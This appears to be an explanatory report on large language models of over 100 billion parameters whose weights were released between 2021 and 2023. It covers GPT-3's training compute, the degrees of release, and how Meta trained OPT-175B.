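# Publicly released language models of over 100 billion parameters, 2021–2023

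## GPT-3 and what it takes to train a model of its size

A large language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by computing how probable each possible next word is. By repeating that step, it can answer a question, translate a sentence or draft an article. Between 2021 and 2023, several companies, publicly funded projects and Chinese institutions trained language models with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and let outsiders obtain them. People often took these releases as evidence that many organisations could build frontier models, meaning models among the most capable of the time. Whether they were right depends on facts such as who paid for the training and what the outsiders received.

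These models were commonly measured against GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI described in May 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that it had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of the same general design. Earlier models usually needed further training on thousands of labelled examples for each new task, whereas GPT-3 could often perform a new task with only a few examples in its input. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4 per cent this way, compared with a previous best of 68.0. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the sensible ending to a story, it scored 79.3 per cent, below the 85.6 per cent achieved by a model with training specific to such tasks.

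### Parameters, tokens and weights

Each parameter plays a small part in predicting the next piece of text. The network turns text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, 96 in GPT-3. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters and adds up the products. Training sets the parameters. The developer's software feeds real text through the network, compares each prediction with what comes next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

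OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens of text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, alone held 410 billion tokens. The training run covered less than half of that copy but went over Wikipedia more than three times, because OpenAI considered Wikipedia better text.

When training ends, the parameter values stop changing and are saved in a file as the model's weights. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes. Anyone with the file and machines with enough memory to load it can run the model, examine it or train it further without needing the original data or asking the developer.

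### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, in practice additions and multiplications). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the rule of thumb that the field still uses:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six is the number of operations per parameter per token. Processing a token takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. For GPT-3, the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10^23 because they start from an unrounded 174.6 billion parameters. The formula leaves out the work of comparing the tokens in a passage with one another,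 which they estimate is typically less than a tenth of the total.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that a developer with a fixed budget can trade N for D, since the two are multiplied together. Training a model with half the parameters on twice the text takes the same compute. Compute is therefore a better guide than size to what a developer had to spend. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier used compute to decide which models to group with GPT-3. He included models that predict text, use all their parameters on every token, and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train. The rest of this report calls these models "GPT-3-class".

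GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning that every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only one or a few of them. For example, a model with 10 billion parameters shared by all tokens and 100 experts of 5 billion each would have 510 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as GPT-3. But if each token were sent to one expert, it would use only 15 billion parameters, and training on 300 billion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of GPT-3's compute.

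A model's total size determines how much memory it occupies but is a poor guide to the compute needed to train it. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) describes Switch-C, a Google model with 1.57 trillion parameters, over 140 times as many as the 11 billion in Google's dense T5-XXL. Switch-C needed 890 billion operations per sequence of text, about a seventh of T5-XXL's 6.3 trillion. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) puts the total training compute for a 1.5-trillion-parameter Switch Transformer at 8.22 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a quarter of GPT-3's.

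### Why the work needs hundreds of processors

Developers train these models on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. No single GPU of the period had enough memory or speed to train GPT-3.

Training a model takes far more memory than storing its finished weights. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted 16 bytes per parameter under the usual method: two for the parameter, two for its latest correction, and twelve for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages used to calculate the corrections. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same accounting. For GPT-3, the total is 2.8 terabytes. OpenAI trained it on Nvidia V100 GPUs, which had at most 32 gigabytes each, so holding these values would have taken at least 88 of them. The intermediate results of the calculation need additional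 memory, also tens of gigabytes for a model this large.

Training GPT-3 in a practical amount of time takes many more chips than holding it does. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, estimated that a single V100 would need about 288 years to train it. *Carbontracker* (2020) gives a figure of about 310 V100s running for 90 days, but assumes that every chip works at its theoretical peak. Chips in a large cluster never do, because they wait for data and for each other. Patterson and colleagues, using OpenAI's measurements, give 24.6 trillion operations per second per chip, a fifth of the peak. At that speed, the 88 chips that could just hold the model would have needed more than four and a half years to train it. Patterson and colleagues list 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days and 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity.

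Spreading one calculation over so many chips is an engineering problem of its own. Narayanan and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, combined three methods:

- Tensor parallelism cuts up the multiplications within a layer, so that several GPUs each compute a slice. They must exchange results at every layer, which is practical only over the very fast links inside one server, typically among eight GPUs.
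- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different servers, and batches of text move along them as on an assembly line. Servers stand idle while the line fills and empties. With p stages and a batch cut into m pieces, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the useful time, so 12 stages and 120 pieces waste about 9 per cent.
- Data parallelism runs several complete copies of the whole arrangement on different text and pools their corrections.

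The team spread each copy of a GPT-3-sized model over 96 of Nvidia's newer A100 GPUs. They estimated that four copies, or 384 GPUs, would finish 300 billion tokens in 84 days, 768 GPUs in 43 days, and 1,536 GPUs in 23 days. Each doubling of the hardware nearly halves the time, which is close to ideal. But when the team tried ZeRO's memory-saving method without the first two techniques, the estimate was 74 days with either 768 or 1,536 GPUs. A poor combination of methods could halve the speed even on a good network.

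Training a model of this size took more than money for chips. One participant in the discussions behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) compared the work to experiments at large particle accelerators, which need many people with different specialisms. Mistakes were also hard to undo. Brown and colleagues found after training that a bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training text, and they could not afford to train the model again. Cottier later estimated that computing for the final run alone cost about $12 million. Nvidia's team published its software, which saved later groups some of the engineering work, but they still needed the hardware.

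### What OpenAI offered instead of the weights

OpenAI published the paper but did not release the model's weights. On 11 June 2020 it opened an API, a service that lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's servers and receive the model's continuation. Customers had to apply for access, which began with a free two-month private beta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the models: sales would help pay for its research, few besides larger companies could afford to run the models, and it could cut off customers who misused the API but could not take back weights it had released.

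In September 2020, Microsoft, which had supplied the cluster for GPT-3's training, announced that it would "exclusively license" the model (Microsoft, 2020). The licence did not stop OpenAI from selling access through its own API, as InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) noted at the time. OpenAI (2020) described the deal as a licence for Microsoft's own products and services.

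The API was arguably better than the weights for building an application, since it came with the hardware, but it was a poor substitute for researchers who wanted to study the model. They could not look at the parameters or see what happened between the layers. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, mentions that people inferred even the sizes of the models on offer by running a set of standard tests through the API. OpenAI also said that it was constantly upgrading the technology, which suited customers but meant that an experiment might not give the same result a few months later. Research also depended on OpenAI's permission. Its academic programme had tens of thousands of applicants and started with, in the company's words, "a very limited number of researchers".

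Accounts differ on whether outsiders could adapt GPT-3 at first. OpenAI advertised further training on a customer's own examples in its announcement, while Solaiman classes the original GPT-3 service as one that allowed only queries. Any such training would have happened on OpenAI's servers and on its terms. By 2022 customers could fine-tune GPT-3 (train it further on a narrower set of text) through the API, but Cottier still found demand for the weights themselves.

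### Four degrees of release

The terms "open" and "closed" are too coarse to describe the releases that followed GPT-3. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between them a false dichotomy and builds on Solaiman's scale, which has six levels from fully closed to fully open. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still uses that scale as a starting point. Four degrees of openness are enough to describe models over 100 billion parameters.

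| Degree of release | What an outsider gets | What the developer controls afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced only | A paper or a press release | Everything | Gopher, from Google's sister company DeepMind |
| API access | Use of the model on the developer's servers | Who uses it, for what, and which version | GPT-3 |
| Gated release | The weights, if the developer approves the application | Who receives a copy from it | OPT-175B, from Meta |
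| Open download | The weights, without individual approval | Very little in practice | BLOOM, from the BigScience research project |

In this report, a "publicly released" model from 2021 to 2023 is one whose weights were available through either a gated release or an open download. In both cases people outside the developer get the weights, and the developer cannot undo that. Solaiman observes that researchers approved for a gated release can pass files to colleagues who never applied, and that the developer cannot fully track this. Gating still keeps out people without the right affiliation or contacts, so a gated model is not an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The developer of an open-weight model may not have disclosed its training data or code. Many people say "open source" whether or not the developer has disclosed them, which hides the difference between being able to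 use a model and being able to check how it was made.

The threshold of 100 billion parameters is even cruder. It is a round number a little below GPT-3's size, and no ability suddenly appears at that size. With the 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP it used to train GPT-3, OpenAI could instead have trained a model of 87.5 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. That model would fall below the threshold, yet it might well have been better than GPT-3, since research in 2022 found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Models above the threshold also differ in ways their size does not predict. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, Fedus and colleagues' 1.57-trillion-parameter Switch-C scored 87.7, while a related model with a quarter of the parameters but seven times the arithmetic per sequence scored 89.6.

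## Which models were released and which were only announced

By the end of 2023, eleven separate training efforts had produced language models of more than 100 billion parameters whose weights outsiders could obtain. Eight of these models were dense and three were mixtures of experts. The table lists them by when their weights became available, which does not always match the order of their papers. For example, Google described Switch-C in January 2021 but released its weights about seventeen months later. Active parameters are those a model uses to process a single token.

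| Model | Developer | Country | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Weights available | Degree of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM-2, mixture-of-experts version | Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | China | 198 | about 11 | June 2021 | Gated |
| Meta's 1.1T mixture-of-experts model | Meta | United States | 1,100 | about 9 | December 2021 | Research use only, procedure unclear |
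| OPT-175B | Meta | United States | 175 | 175 | May 2022 | Gated |
| Switch-C | Google | United States | 1,571 | about 1.6 | June 2022 | Open download |
| YaLM-100B | Yandex | Russia | 100 | 100 | June 2022 | Open download |
| BLOOM | BigScience | France, with international partners | 176 | 176 | July 2022 | Open download |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | China | 130 | 130 | August 2022 | Gated |
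| Galactica | Meta | United States | 120 | 120 | November 2022 | Open download |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | 180 | 180 | September 2023 | Open download |
| FLM-101B | BAAI and academic partners | China | 101 | 101 | September 2023 | Open download |
| Yuan 2.0-102B | Inspur | China | 102 | 102 | November 2023 | Open download |

Each row lists the largest model from one training effort. Google and Meta each trained a family of sparse models, and Google's includes a second model above the threshold, Switch-XXL, with 395 billion parameters. Including every such model would lengthen the table without adding any developers.

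Two of the entries in the last column are judgement calls. One is GLM-130B. Tsinghua KEG's project page, *GLM-130B*, says the model's makers wanted anyone, anywhere to be able to download it. But when Ding and Xiao (2023) tested access to Chinese models in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, they had to apply for GLM-130B and state their backgrounds and intended uses. They considered the screening relatively stringent, which makes this a gated release.

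*Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) states that the code and models for Meta's sparse model are "publicly available for research use". Meta's document accompanying the model also limits use to research, but does not explain how a researcher would get the files. The model belongs in the table whether or not Meta vetted applicants, since people outside Meta would have received the weights either way.

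### The sparse releases by Google and Meta

Google at first published only the code for its Switch models. In November 2021, Bajaj (2021) described Switch-C in *The Basics of Language Modeling with Transformers* as apparently the largest language model trained so far. In spring 2022, after Meta released OPT-175B, the newsletter The Batch reported in *GPT-Free* that Google had still not provided the trained weights. This was probably correct at the time but soon went out of date. Fedus and colleagues revised their paper on 16 June 2022, and a footnote in the latest version points to "all model checkpoints" (saved copies of the weights).

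Google Research's *Models* lists nine Switch models for download, with between 8 and 2,048 experts. Hugging Face, which hosts models for others, published its own copy of Switch-C in November 2022. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Switch Transformers C* gives the copy's size as 3.1 terabytes, which is nearly nine times the size of GPT-3's weights.

The downloadable Switch-C model is quite unlike GPT-3. Google removed 15 per cent of the tokens from each training passage and trained the Switch models to predict the missing ones. GPT-3 learned to continue a text, so a user can type a request and read what follows. Hugging Face warns that Switch-C is not ready for practical tasks and that users may need to train it further first.

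Switch-C also does very little arithmetic for its size. It uses about a seventh as many operations as the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, or roughly as many as a dense model with 1.6 billion parameters, which would be less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

Meta's 1.1-trillion-parameter model was more like GPT-3. It continued English text, and Meta tested it by putting a few examples in its input, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. FAIR lists six sources of training text that total about 450 gigabytes, most of it from Common Crawl. For each token, the model needed only 30 per cent more operations than a dense model of 6.7 billion parameters. That is about as many as a dense model of 8.7 billion parameters would need, and a twentieth as many as GPT-3.

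Meta's developers wanted to know whether sparse models could match the quality of dense ones with less compute. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* reports that they did so with about a quarter of the compute when training compute was modest. The advantage shrank as the models grew, and it did not hold for fine-tuning. The largest sparse model still consistently beat the dense 6.7-billion-parameter model, but GPT-3 is about 26 times the size of that dense model, so the result does not show that Meta had matched GPT-3 in 2021.

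FAIR gave reproducing Meta's test results as an example of proper use and noted that generating language was not the model's primary purpose. It did not present the model as something to build on. This may partly explain why people remember OPT-175B as Meta's first large release.

### Who was first

Meta had released "sparse models up to 1.1T" parameters before it released OPT-175B. OPT-175B is often credited as the first public model of GPT-3's size or more, though its developers did not claim that. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) states that only a few well-funded laboratories had full access to large language models, and lists exceptions in its second footnote. These include Meta's sparse models and a dense model of 20 billion parameters from EleutherAI, a volunteer research group.

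*GPT-Free* called OPT-175B the largest open-source language model so far, though not the first. By total parameters, however, Meta's own sparse model was six times as big, and the Chinese CPM-2 was also larger, at 198 billion.

CPM-2 has the best claim to be the first released. *CPM-2* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) announced in June 2021 that all the code and model parameters were available. BAAI's code repository, *Pre-train CPM-2*, lists three files of weights, including the 198-billion-parameter version, with instructions to apply for them on BAAI's download page. The repository gives no exact date for the files, so BAAI may have released the largest one after the paper. Meta's sparse model would be first only if that delay was at least about six months.

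But CPM-2 was a weak precedent for the models that followed. Zhang, Gu and colleagues made the large version by copying a dense 11-billion-parameter model several times to create the experts, then training the result further. Each token goes to one expert, so the large version uses about as many parameters per token as the dense model. Like Switch-C, it was trained to fill gaps in text.

OPT-175B was the first dense model above 100 billion parameters whose weights outsiders could get, though they needed Meta's approval. It used all 175 billion parameters on every token, about 16 times as many as CPM-2 and 20 times the dense equivalent of Meta's sparse model. Its release was therefore the first evidence that a second organisation had trained a model like GPT-3 and was willing to share the weights. The Russian internet company Yandex released YaLM-100B, the first dense model of this size that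 anyone could download, in June 2022, about a week after the date on Google's revised Switch paper.

### Models that stayed with their developers

Before May 2022, developers announced many large models but withheld the weights of nearly all of them. The following table lists the main ones by announcement date.

| Model | Developer | Country | Parameters (billions) | Announced | Access for outsiders |
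|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Lab and partners | China | 207 | April 2021 | Announced only |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | South Korea | 204 | May 2021 | Announced, then API access |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | BAAI | China | 1,750 (sparse) | June 2021 | Announced only |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Israel | 178 | August 2021 | API access |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | China | 245 | October 2021 | API access, by application |
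| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | United States | 530 | October 2021 | Announced, then API access for selected customers |
| Gopher | DeepMind | United Kingdom | 280 | December 2021 | Announced only |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Lab | China | 260 | December 2021 | Announced, then API access to the ERNIE series |
| PaLM | Google | United States | 540 | April 2022 | Announced only |

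Eight of the nine are dense, so in the year before OPT-175B, developers in five countries presented at least eight dense models larger than GPT-3, none of which had weights available to outsiders. The ability to train such models had spread well before anyone shared them, so a count of released models alone would miss most of the developers who had it.

Some of the confusion about this period arises because writers also use "release" to mean publishing a paper. Ding and Xiao write that Chinese developers "released" PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0, and they give a release date for each of the 26 Chinese models in their study. But when they tried to get access in January 2023, they found only four publicly accessible offerings, some of which were APIs. In 2021, Zhang, Gu and colleagues had to postpone comparing CPM-2 with PanGu-α, which they believed was the largest Chinese language model, because PanGu-α's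 parameters were not public.

The name Wu Dao 2.0 is misleading. BAAI presented it in the summer of 2021 as a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, and English-language coverage called it the largest language model ever trained. Ding and Xiao explain that Wu Dao 2.0 was a series of models for different purposes, and that no paper clearly describes the one with 1.75 trillion parameters. Tsinghua KEG, the research group that helped build it, later pointed out that it was a sparse model with 480 experts. BAAI made another model in the series, CPM-2, available to outsiders, but not the 1.75-trillion-parameter model.

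Alibaba's M6-10T, another Chinese model of 2021, shows that such headline sizes were a poor guide to training compute. It had 10 trillion parameters, about 57 times as many as GPT-3, but Ding and Xiao put its training compute at 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/57 of GPT-3's.

A list like this becomes hard to continue after PaLM. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's parameter count when it introduced the model in March 2023, and other leading developers also stopped giving sizes. For closed models from March 2023 onward, it is often impossible to say whether they had more than 100 billion parameters.

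### What Nvidia released

Nvidia released no language model of over 100 billion parameters between 2021 and 2023. It trained the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG with Microsoft, but the two companies never released the weights of the model, which was three times the size of GPT-3. Nvidia's first downloadable model of over 100 billion parameters was Nemotron-4 340B, released in June 2024.

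Nvidia did publish Megatron-LM, the training code after which the big model was partly named. The code dates from September 2019, when Nvidia used it to train a model of 8 billion parameters. That version introduced an efficient form of tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs share the work of a single layer. Nvidia later extended the code to combine the three methods of dividing up work that Narayanan and colleagues described.

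A layer in a model like GPT-3 has two main parts, one of which, the feed-forward part, handles each token separately. It multiplies the list of numbers that represents the token by a large grid of parameters, applies a simple function to every number in the result, and then multiplies by a second grid. In a model with OPT-175B's dimensions, the first grid alone has about 600 million parameters.

Megatron-LM cuts A into vertical strips and B into matching horizontal strips, and each GPU stores one strip of each. With eight GPUs, the calculation becomes:

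f(XA)B = f(XA₁)B₁ + f(XA₂)B₂ + … + f(XA₈)B₈

Each GPU can compute one term on the right without waiting for the other seven, because f acts on every number separately. The GPUs communicate only at the end, when they add up the eight terms, and the sum is the same as one very large GPU would produce. If the programmers had cut A into horizontal strips instead, the GPUs would also have had to add up their results before applying f, since f of a sum is not the sum of the f's.

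The other part of the layer, attention, compares the tokens of a passage with one another and is even easier to divide. OPT-175B has 96 attention heads in each layer, each of which makes its own comparison, so eight GPUs can take 12 heads each and then add up the results. That makes two exchanges per layer when the model processes text, or 192 for a model with 96 layers. Training needs about as many again to work out the corrections.

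Several of the models in both tables depended on this work:

- Meta used Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism for OPT-175B, alongside a method of its own for spreading the stored values over all the GPUs. Zhang, Roller and colleagues switched to a newer version of Megatron during the run and found that it was faster.
- BigScience built the training software for BLOOM on Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, a similar library from Microsoft.
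- AI21 Labs used the code for Jurassic-1 Jumbo, and Nvidia and Microsoft used it for Megatron-Turing NLG.
- Zhang, Gu and colleagues adopted the same way of splitting layers for CPM-2 and spread each copy of the model over four GPUs.

Google did not need Nvidia's Megatron-LM, because it trained the Switch models with its own software and designed them for its own chips. But even Meta, despite its size, used Megatron-LM rather than write everything again. The GPUs usually came from Nvidia too. Developers explicitly said they had trained without Nvidia's GPUs for only 3 of the 26 Chinese models that Ding and Xiao studied.

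### Fine-tuned descendants and the final count

The first table omits some models above 100 billion parameters that outsiders could also obtain. BigScience made BLOOMZ by training BLOOM further to follow instructions, and Meta made OPT-IML from OPT in the same way. The Chinese company Tiger Research built TigerBot-180B from BLOOM.

A model built from the weights of another model in the table is counted with that model and does not get its own row. Otherwise the count would mix models trained from scratch with models that may have needed far less compute. Under the formula C ≈ 6ND, training a finished model of GPT-3's size on another 3 billion tokens takes one per cent of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The rule matters most for TigerBot-180B, because Tiger Research appears nowhere else in the table, and a separate row would suggest that one more Chinese company had trained a model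 of this size from scratch. CPM-2 has its own row because its developers started from a smaller model of their own, which is not in the table.

With the descendants set aside, the eleven training efforts divide as follows.

| Country | Company | Publicly funded body | University and company together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 (Yuan 2.0-102B) | 2 (CPM-2, FLM-101B) | 1 (GLM-130B) | 4 |
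| United States | 4 (Meta's three models, Switch-C) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Russia | 1 (YaLM-100B) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| France, with international partners | 0 | 1 (BLOOM) | 0 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0 | 1 (Falcon-180B) | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |

The middle columns are less clear-cut for China than for the other countries. BAAI is a non-profit sponsored by the science ministry and the Beijing authorities, but its leaders come from companies as well as universities. Ding and Xiao also list it as a developer of GLM-130B, along with Tsinghua and the start-up Zhipu AI.

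The eleven efforts came from seven groups, if the Chinese institutions BAAI and Tsinghua are counted as one. Meta accounts for three of the efforts, and BAAI and Tsinghua, separately or together, for another three. Google's only entry is a sparse model. The other six groups, in five countries, released eight dense models between May 2022 and November 2023.

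## Models released by Meta and Yandex

Meta and Yandex each used a large cluster for about two months to train a model like GPT-3, then shared the weights with outsiders for free. They gave similar reasons, although their circumstances in the first half of 2022 were very different.

### Meta's case for sharing OPT-175B

Meta announced OPT-175B on 3 May 2022. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) argued that keeping large language models inside a few laboratories held back work on known faults such as bias and toxic output. Meta wanted researchers in universities, government and civil society to be able to test the same model, which GPT-3's API did not allow because OpenAI kept upgrading the model.

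At Meta, Zhang, Roller and colleagues mainly wanted to replicate GPT-3, so they deliberately left out the known methods of reducing toxic output. In *Meta has built a massive new language AI*, an MIT Technology Review article from the day of the announcement, Meta AI's managing director Joelle Pineau said that the team had tried to match GPT-3's toxicity as well as its accuracy.

Meta's researchers also argued that sharing one model would reduce carbon emissions, because laboratories would not each have to train their own. They estimated that training OPT-175B emitted the equivalent of 75 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with published estimates of 500 tons for GPT-3 and 380 for Gopher. According to a footnote, including trial runs, smaller models and downtime would roughly double Meta's figure. But sharing would reduce emissions only if other laboratories were content with a copy of GPT-3,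 which was two years old, and by May 2022 several of them had already trained larger models.

Outside observers suspected that Meta had other motives too. *GPT-Free* suggested that the company wanted to repair its reputation, attract engineers and embarrass OpenAI. TNW's *Meta's free GPT-3 replica exposes the business benefits of AI transparency* (2022) pointed out that Meta would get experts to look for flaws in its model without paying them. Neither offers evidence of what Meta's managers were thinking, but Pineau said in IEEE Spectrum's *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI* (2022) that many groups inside Meta were interested in using OPT-175B commercially, although the OPT paper calls the technology premature for that. Meta later built a new version of its chatbot BlenderBot on OPT-175B.

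By late July, more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for the weights, and Meta had approved 668 organisations in 49 countries, including about 300 universities. Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022) explains that staff checked every request by hand and gave priority to applicants with publications and an institutional email address. Far more organisations could now study a model of this size than before, but Meta's rules favoured established researchers, even though it had said it wanted "to bring more voices to the table".

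OpenAI had kept GPT-3's weights to itself partly to guard against misuse. In *In the Name of Openness*, Giansiracusa (2022) compared this position with Meta's and cautiously sided with Meta. He argued that nobody can keep a technology secret forever, and that misinformation was already cheap to produce because GPT-3's API sold 10,000 words for as little as a penny. OpenAI could still monitor those words, which weakens the price argument. Giansiracusa conceded this but thought that monitoring would run into the usual difficulties of content moderation.

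### Five engineers and 1,000 GPUs

*Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) summarises a talk by Susan Zhang, the OPT paper's first author. Meta gave five engineers about 1,000 GPUs for three months. They calculated that training would take 33 days without interruption, which left two months for designing and tuning the model. They actually spent about one month preparing, and the final run took two months.

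The training text came to about 180 billion tokens, most of it English, so the planned 300 billion tokens of training meant going through it about 1.7 times on average. The text combined books, news and stories from earlier collections, parts of the Pile (a public collection assembled by EleutherAI), and comments from Reddit. Reddit discussions branch, so the team kept only the longest chain of replies in each thread. They also removed near-duplicate documents, which were common in the Pile, and left out parts of the Pile that had caused sudden jumps in gradient size when the team trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

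The team made about ten false starts in the first month. They began with settings from another project at their laboratory and moved towards those published for GPT-3, often undoing changes. They also found a bug in the code that split layers between GPUs. The eleventh attempt was meant to be the full run, but it also became unstable, and the team made further changes before the twelfth.

Full training began on 5 November 2021. The twelfth run started on 11 November and ended 56 days later, on 6 January 2022. It used 992 Nvidia A100 GPUs, which Meta rented from a cloud provider. Terms in the team's notes suggest that the provider was Microsoft, which also supplied the computing for GPT-3.

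### Broken machines and diverging runs

All the GPUs in such a run work in step, so a single failure can stop the whole job. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts caused by hardware failures. Each time, they paused training, ran tests to find the faulty machines, removed them, and resumed from the last checkpoint. They took more than 100 machines out of service and estimate that the job also restarted automatically at least 70 times. If each machine held the usual eight GPUs, the run used only 124 machines at a time.

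That comes to at least 105 restarts in about two months, or roughly one every 14 hours. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, counts more than 40 interruptions within one two-week period. It also reports one or two GPU failures a week for BLOOM, which BigScience trained on 384 GPUs. Scaled to the 992 GPUs used for OPT-175B, BLOOM's rate would be about three to five failures a week, compared with about twelve restarts a week for OPT-175B. The two counts do not cover exactly the same kinds of fault, but Meta's cluster seems to have been unusually unreliable.

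The other recurring problem was divergence. The loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the text, normally falls during training, quickly at first and then slowly. When a run diverges, the loss shoots up and does not recover, so continuing wastes computing time. Zhang and colleagues responded by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the parameters. Smaller steps are less likely to overshoot, but they also slow learning, so the team could not simply have used a very low rate from the start.

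Choosing the checkpoint took some judgement. The team noticed that when the loss diverged, the outputs of the model's final layer also tended to grow suddenly and the loss scale tended to fall to zero.

The loss scale was needed because the model's weights were stored as 16-bit numbers in the FP16 format, whose smallest positive value is about 6 × 10^-8. Many corrections are smaller than that and would be rounded to zero. The software therefore multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing the corrections, then divides them by the same factor. If a result is too large for the format, the software skips that step and reduces the factor. If this happens repeatedly, the factor becomes so small that the corrections round to zero and the model stops learning. Zhang and colleagues restarted only from points where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the final layer's numbers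 shrank.

Teague said that not using bfloat16, another 16-bit format, was an oversight by the team. Bfloat16 is less precise than FP16 but covers about the same range as a 32-bit number, so it largely avoids this problem.

Early in training, the team also lowered the limit on the overall size of each correction from 1.0 to 0.3. At one point they replaced AdamW, the method that turns corrections into parameter changes, with a simpler one, but the model soon stopped improving and they switched back.

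Google's developers handled the same kind of trouble differently when they trained PaLM. They had noticed that sudden rises in the loss coincided with particular batches of text, so they restarted from before the rise and skipped a few batches. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) attributes the instability to Adam, the method from which AdamW derives, because it was the only element that all the large training runs had in common. The paper proposes that Adam can start taking large steps that no longer go in a useful direction. In its experiments, a model with 546 billion parameters had prominent spikes, one with 65 billion had moderate ones, and the smaller models did not diverge. Yet Zhang reported that Meta's 66-billion-parameter OPT model was even less stable than the one with 175 billion, so size was evidently not the only cause.

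### Thirty-four days of computing in two months

In a closing note published with its logbook, the team stated that training on 300 billion tokens had taken 4.30 × 10^23 FLOP. Zhang and colleagues give the speed of each GPU as up to 147 trillion operations per second. The time the cluster needed was therefore:

992 × 147 × 10^12 ≈ 1.46 × 10^17 FLOP per second

4.30 × 10^23 ÷ 1.46 × 10^17 ≈ 2.95 × 10^6 seconds, or about 34 days

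The closing note's figure of 33 days is based on 1,024 GPUs. The 32 extra GPUs may be spares, since Zhang said the team learned to hold a few back to replace broken ones.

OPT-175B has the same number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) as GPT-3, so the usual formula, 6ND, gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP for both. The compute reported for OPT-175B is over a third higher than this estimate.

The likely reason is a technique called activation recomputation. To work out the corrections, the software needs the intermediate results, or activations, from every layer. Storing them all takes up a lot of memory. The software can instead discard most of them and calculate them again when it needs them, which means processing the text through the model a second time. That adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six:

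8ND = 8 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The small remainder can be checked too. Narayanan and colleagues at Nvidia published a more exact formula for training with recomputation:

FLOP per token = 96Lh² × (1 + s/6h + V/16Lh)

Here L is the number of layers (96), h the length of the list of numbers that represents each token (12,288), s the number of tokens in a passage (2,048) and V the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary (about 50,000). A model of this design has about 12Lh² parameters, so 96Lh² is about 8N. The term s/6h adds 2.8 per cent for comparing the tokens in a passage with each other, and the last term adds 0.3 per cent for calculating the probability of every possible next token. The result is 1.43 × 10^12 FLOP per token, or 4.30 × 10^23 for 300 billion tokens. The total matches the closing note to three digits, so Meta almost certainly counted the recomputation.

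Estimates of how much time the team lost depend on whether the figure of 147 trillion operations per second includes recomputation. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* compares an ideal of 25 days with an actual 57 and concludes that failures wasted 56 per cent of the time. Dividing 6ND by the cluster's speed gives 25 days. But if the figure includes recomputation, as the team's own estimate of 33 days implies, the GPUs had 34 days of work. The twelfth run took 56 days, or 62 counting from 5 November. On those figures, the cluster lost between 39 and 45 per cent of the time.

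Hardware failures probably do not account for all of the lost time. If they did, each of the 105 restarts would have taken five or six hours on average. Every return to an earlier checkpoint also meant repeating work, and "up to" 147 trillion suggests that the GPUs sometimes ran more slowly.

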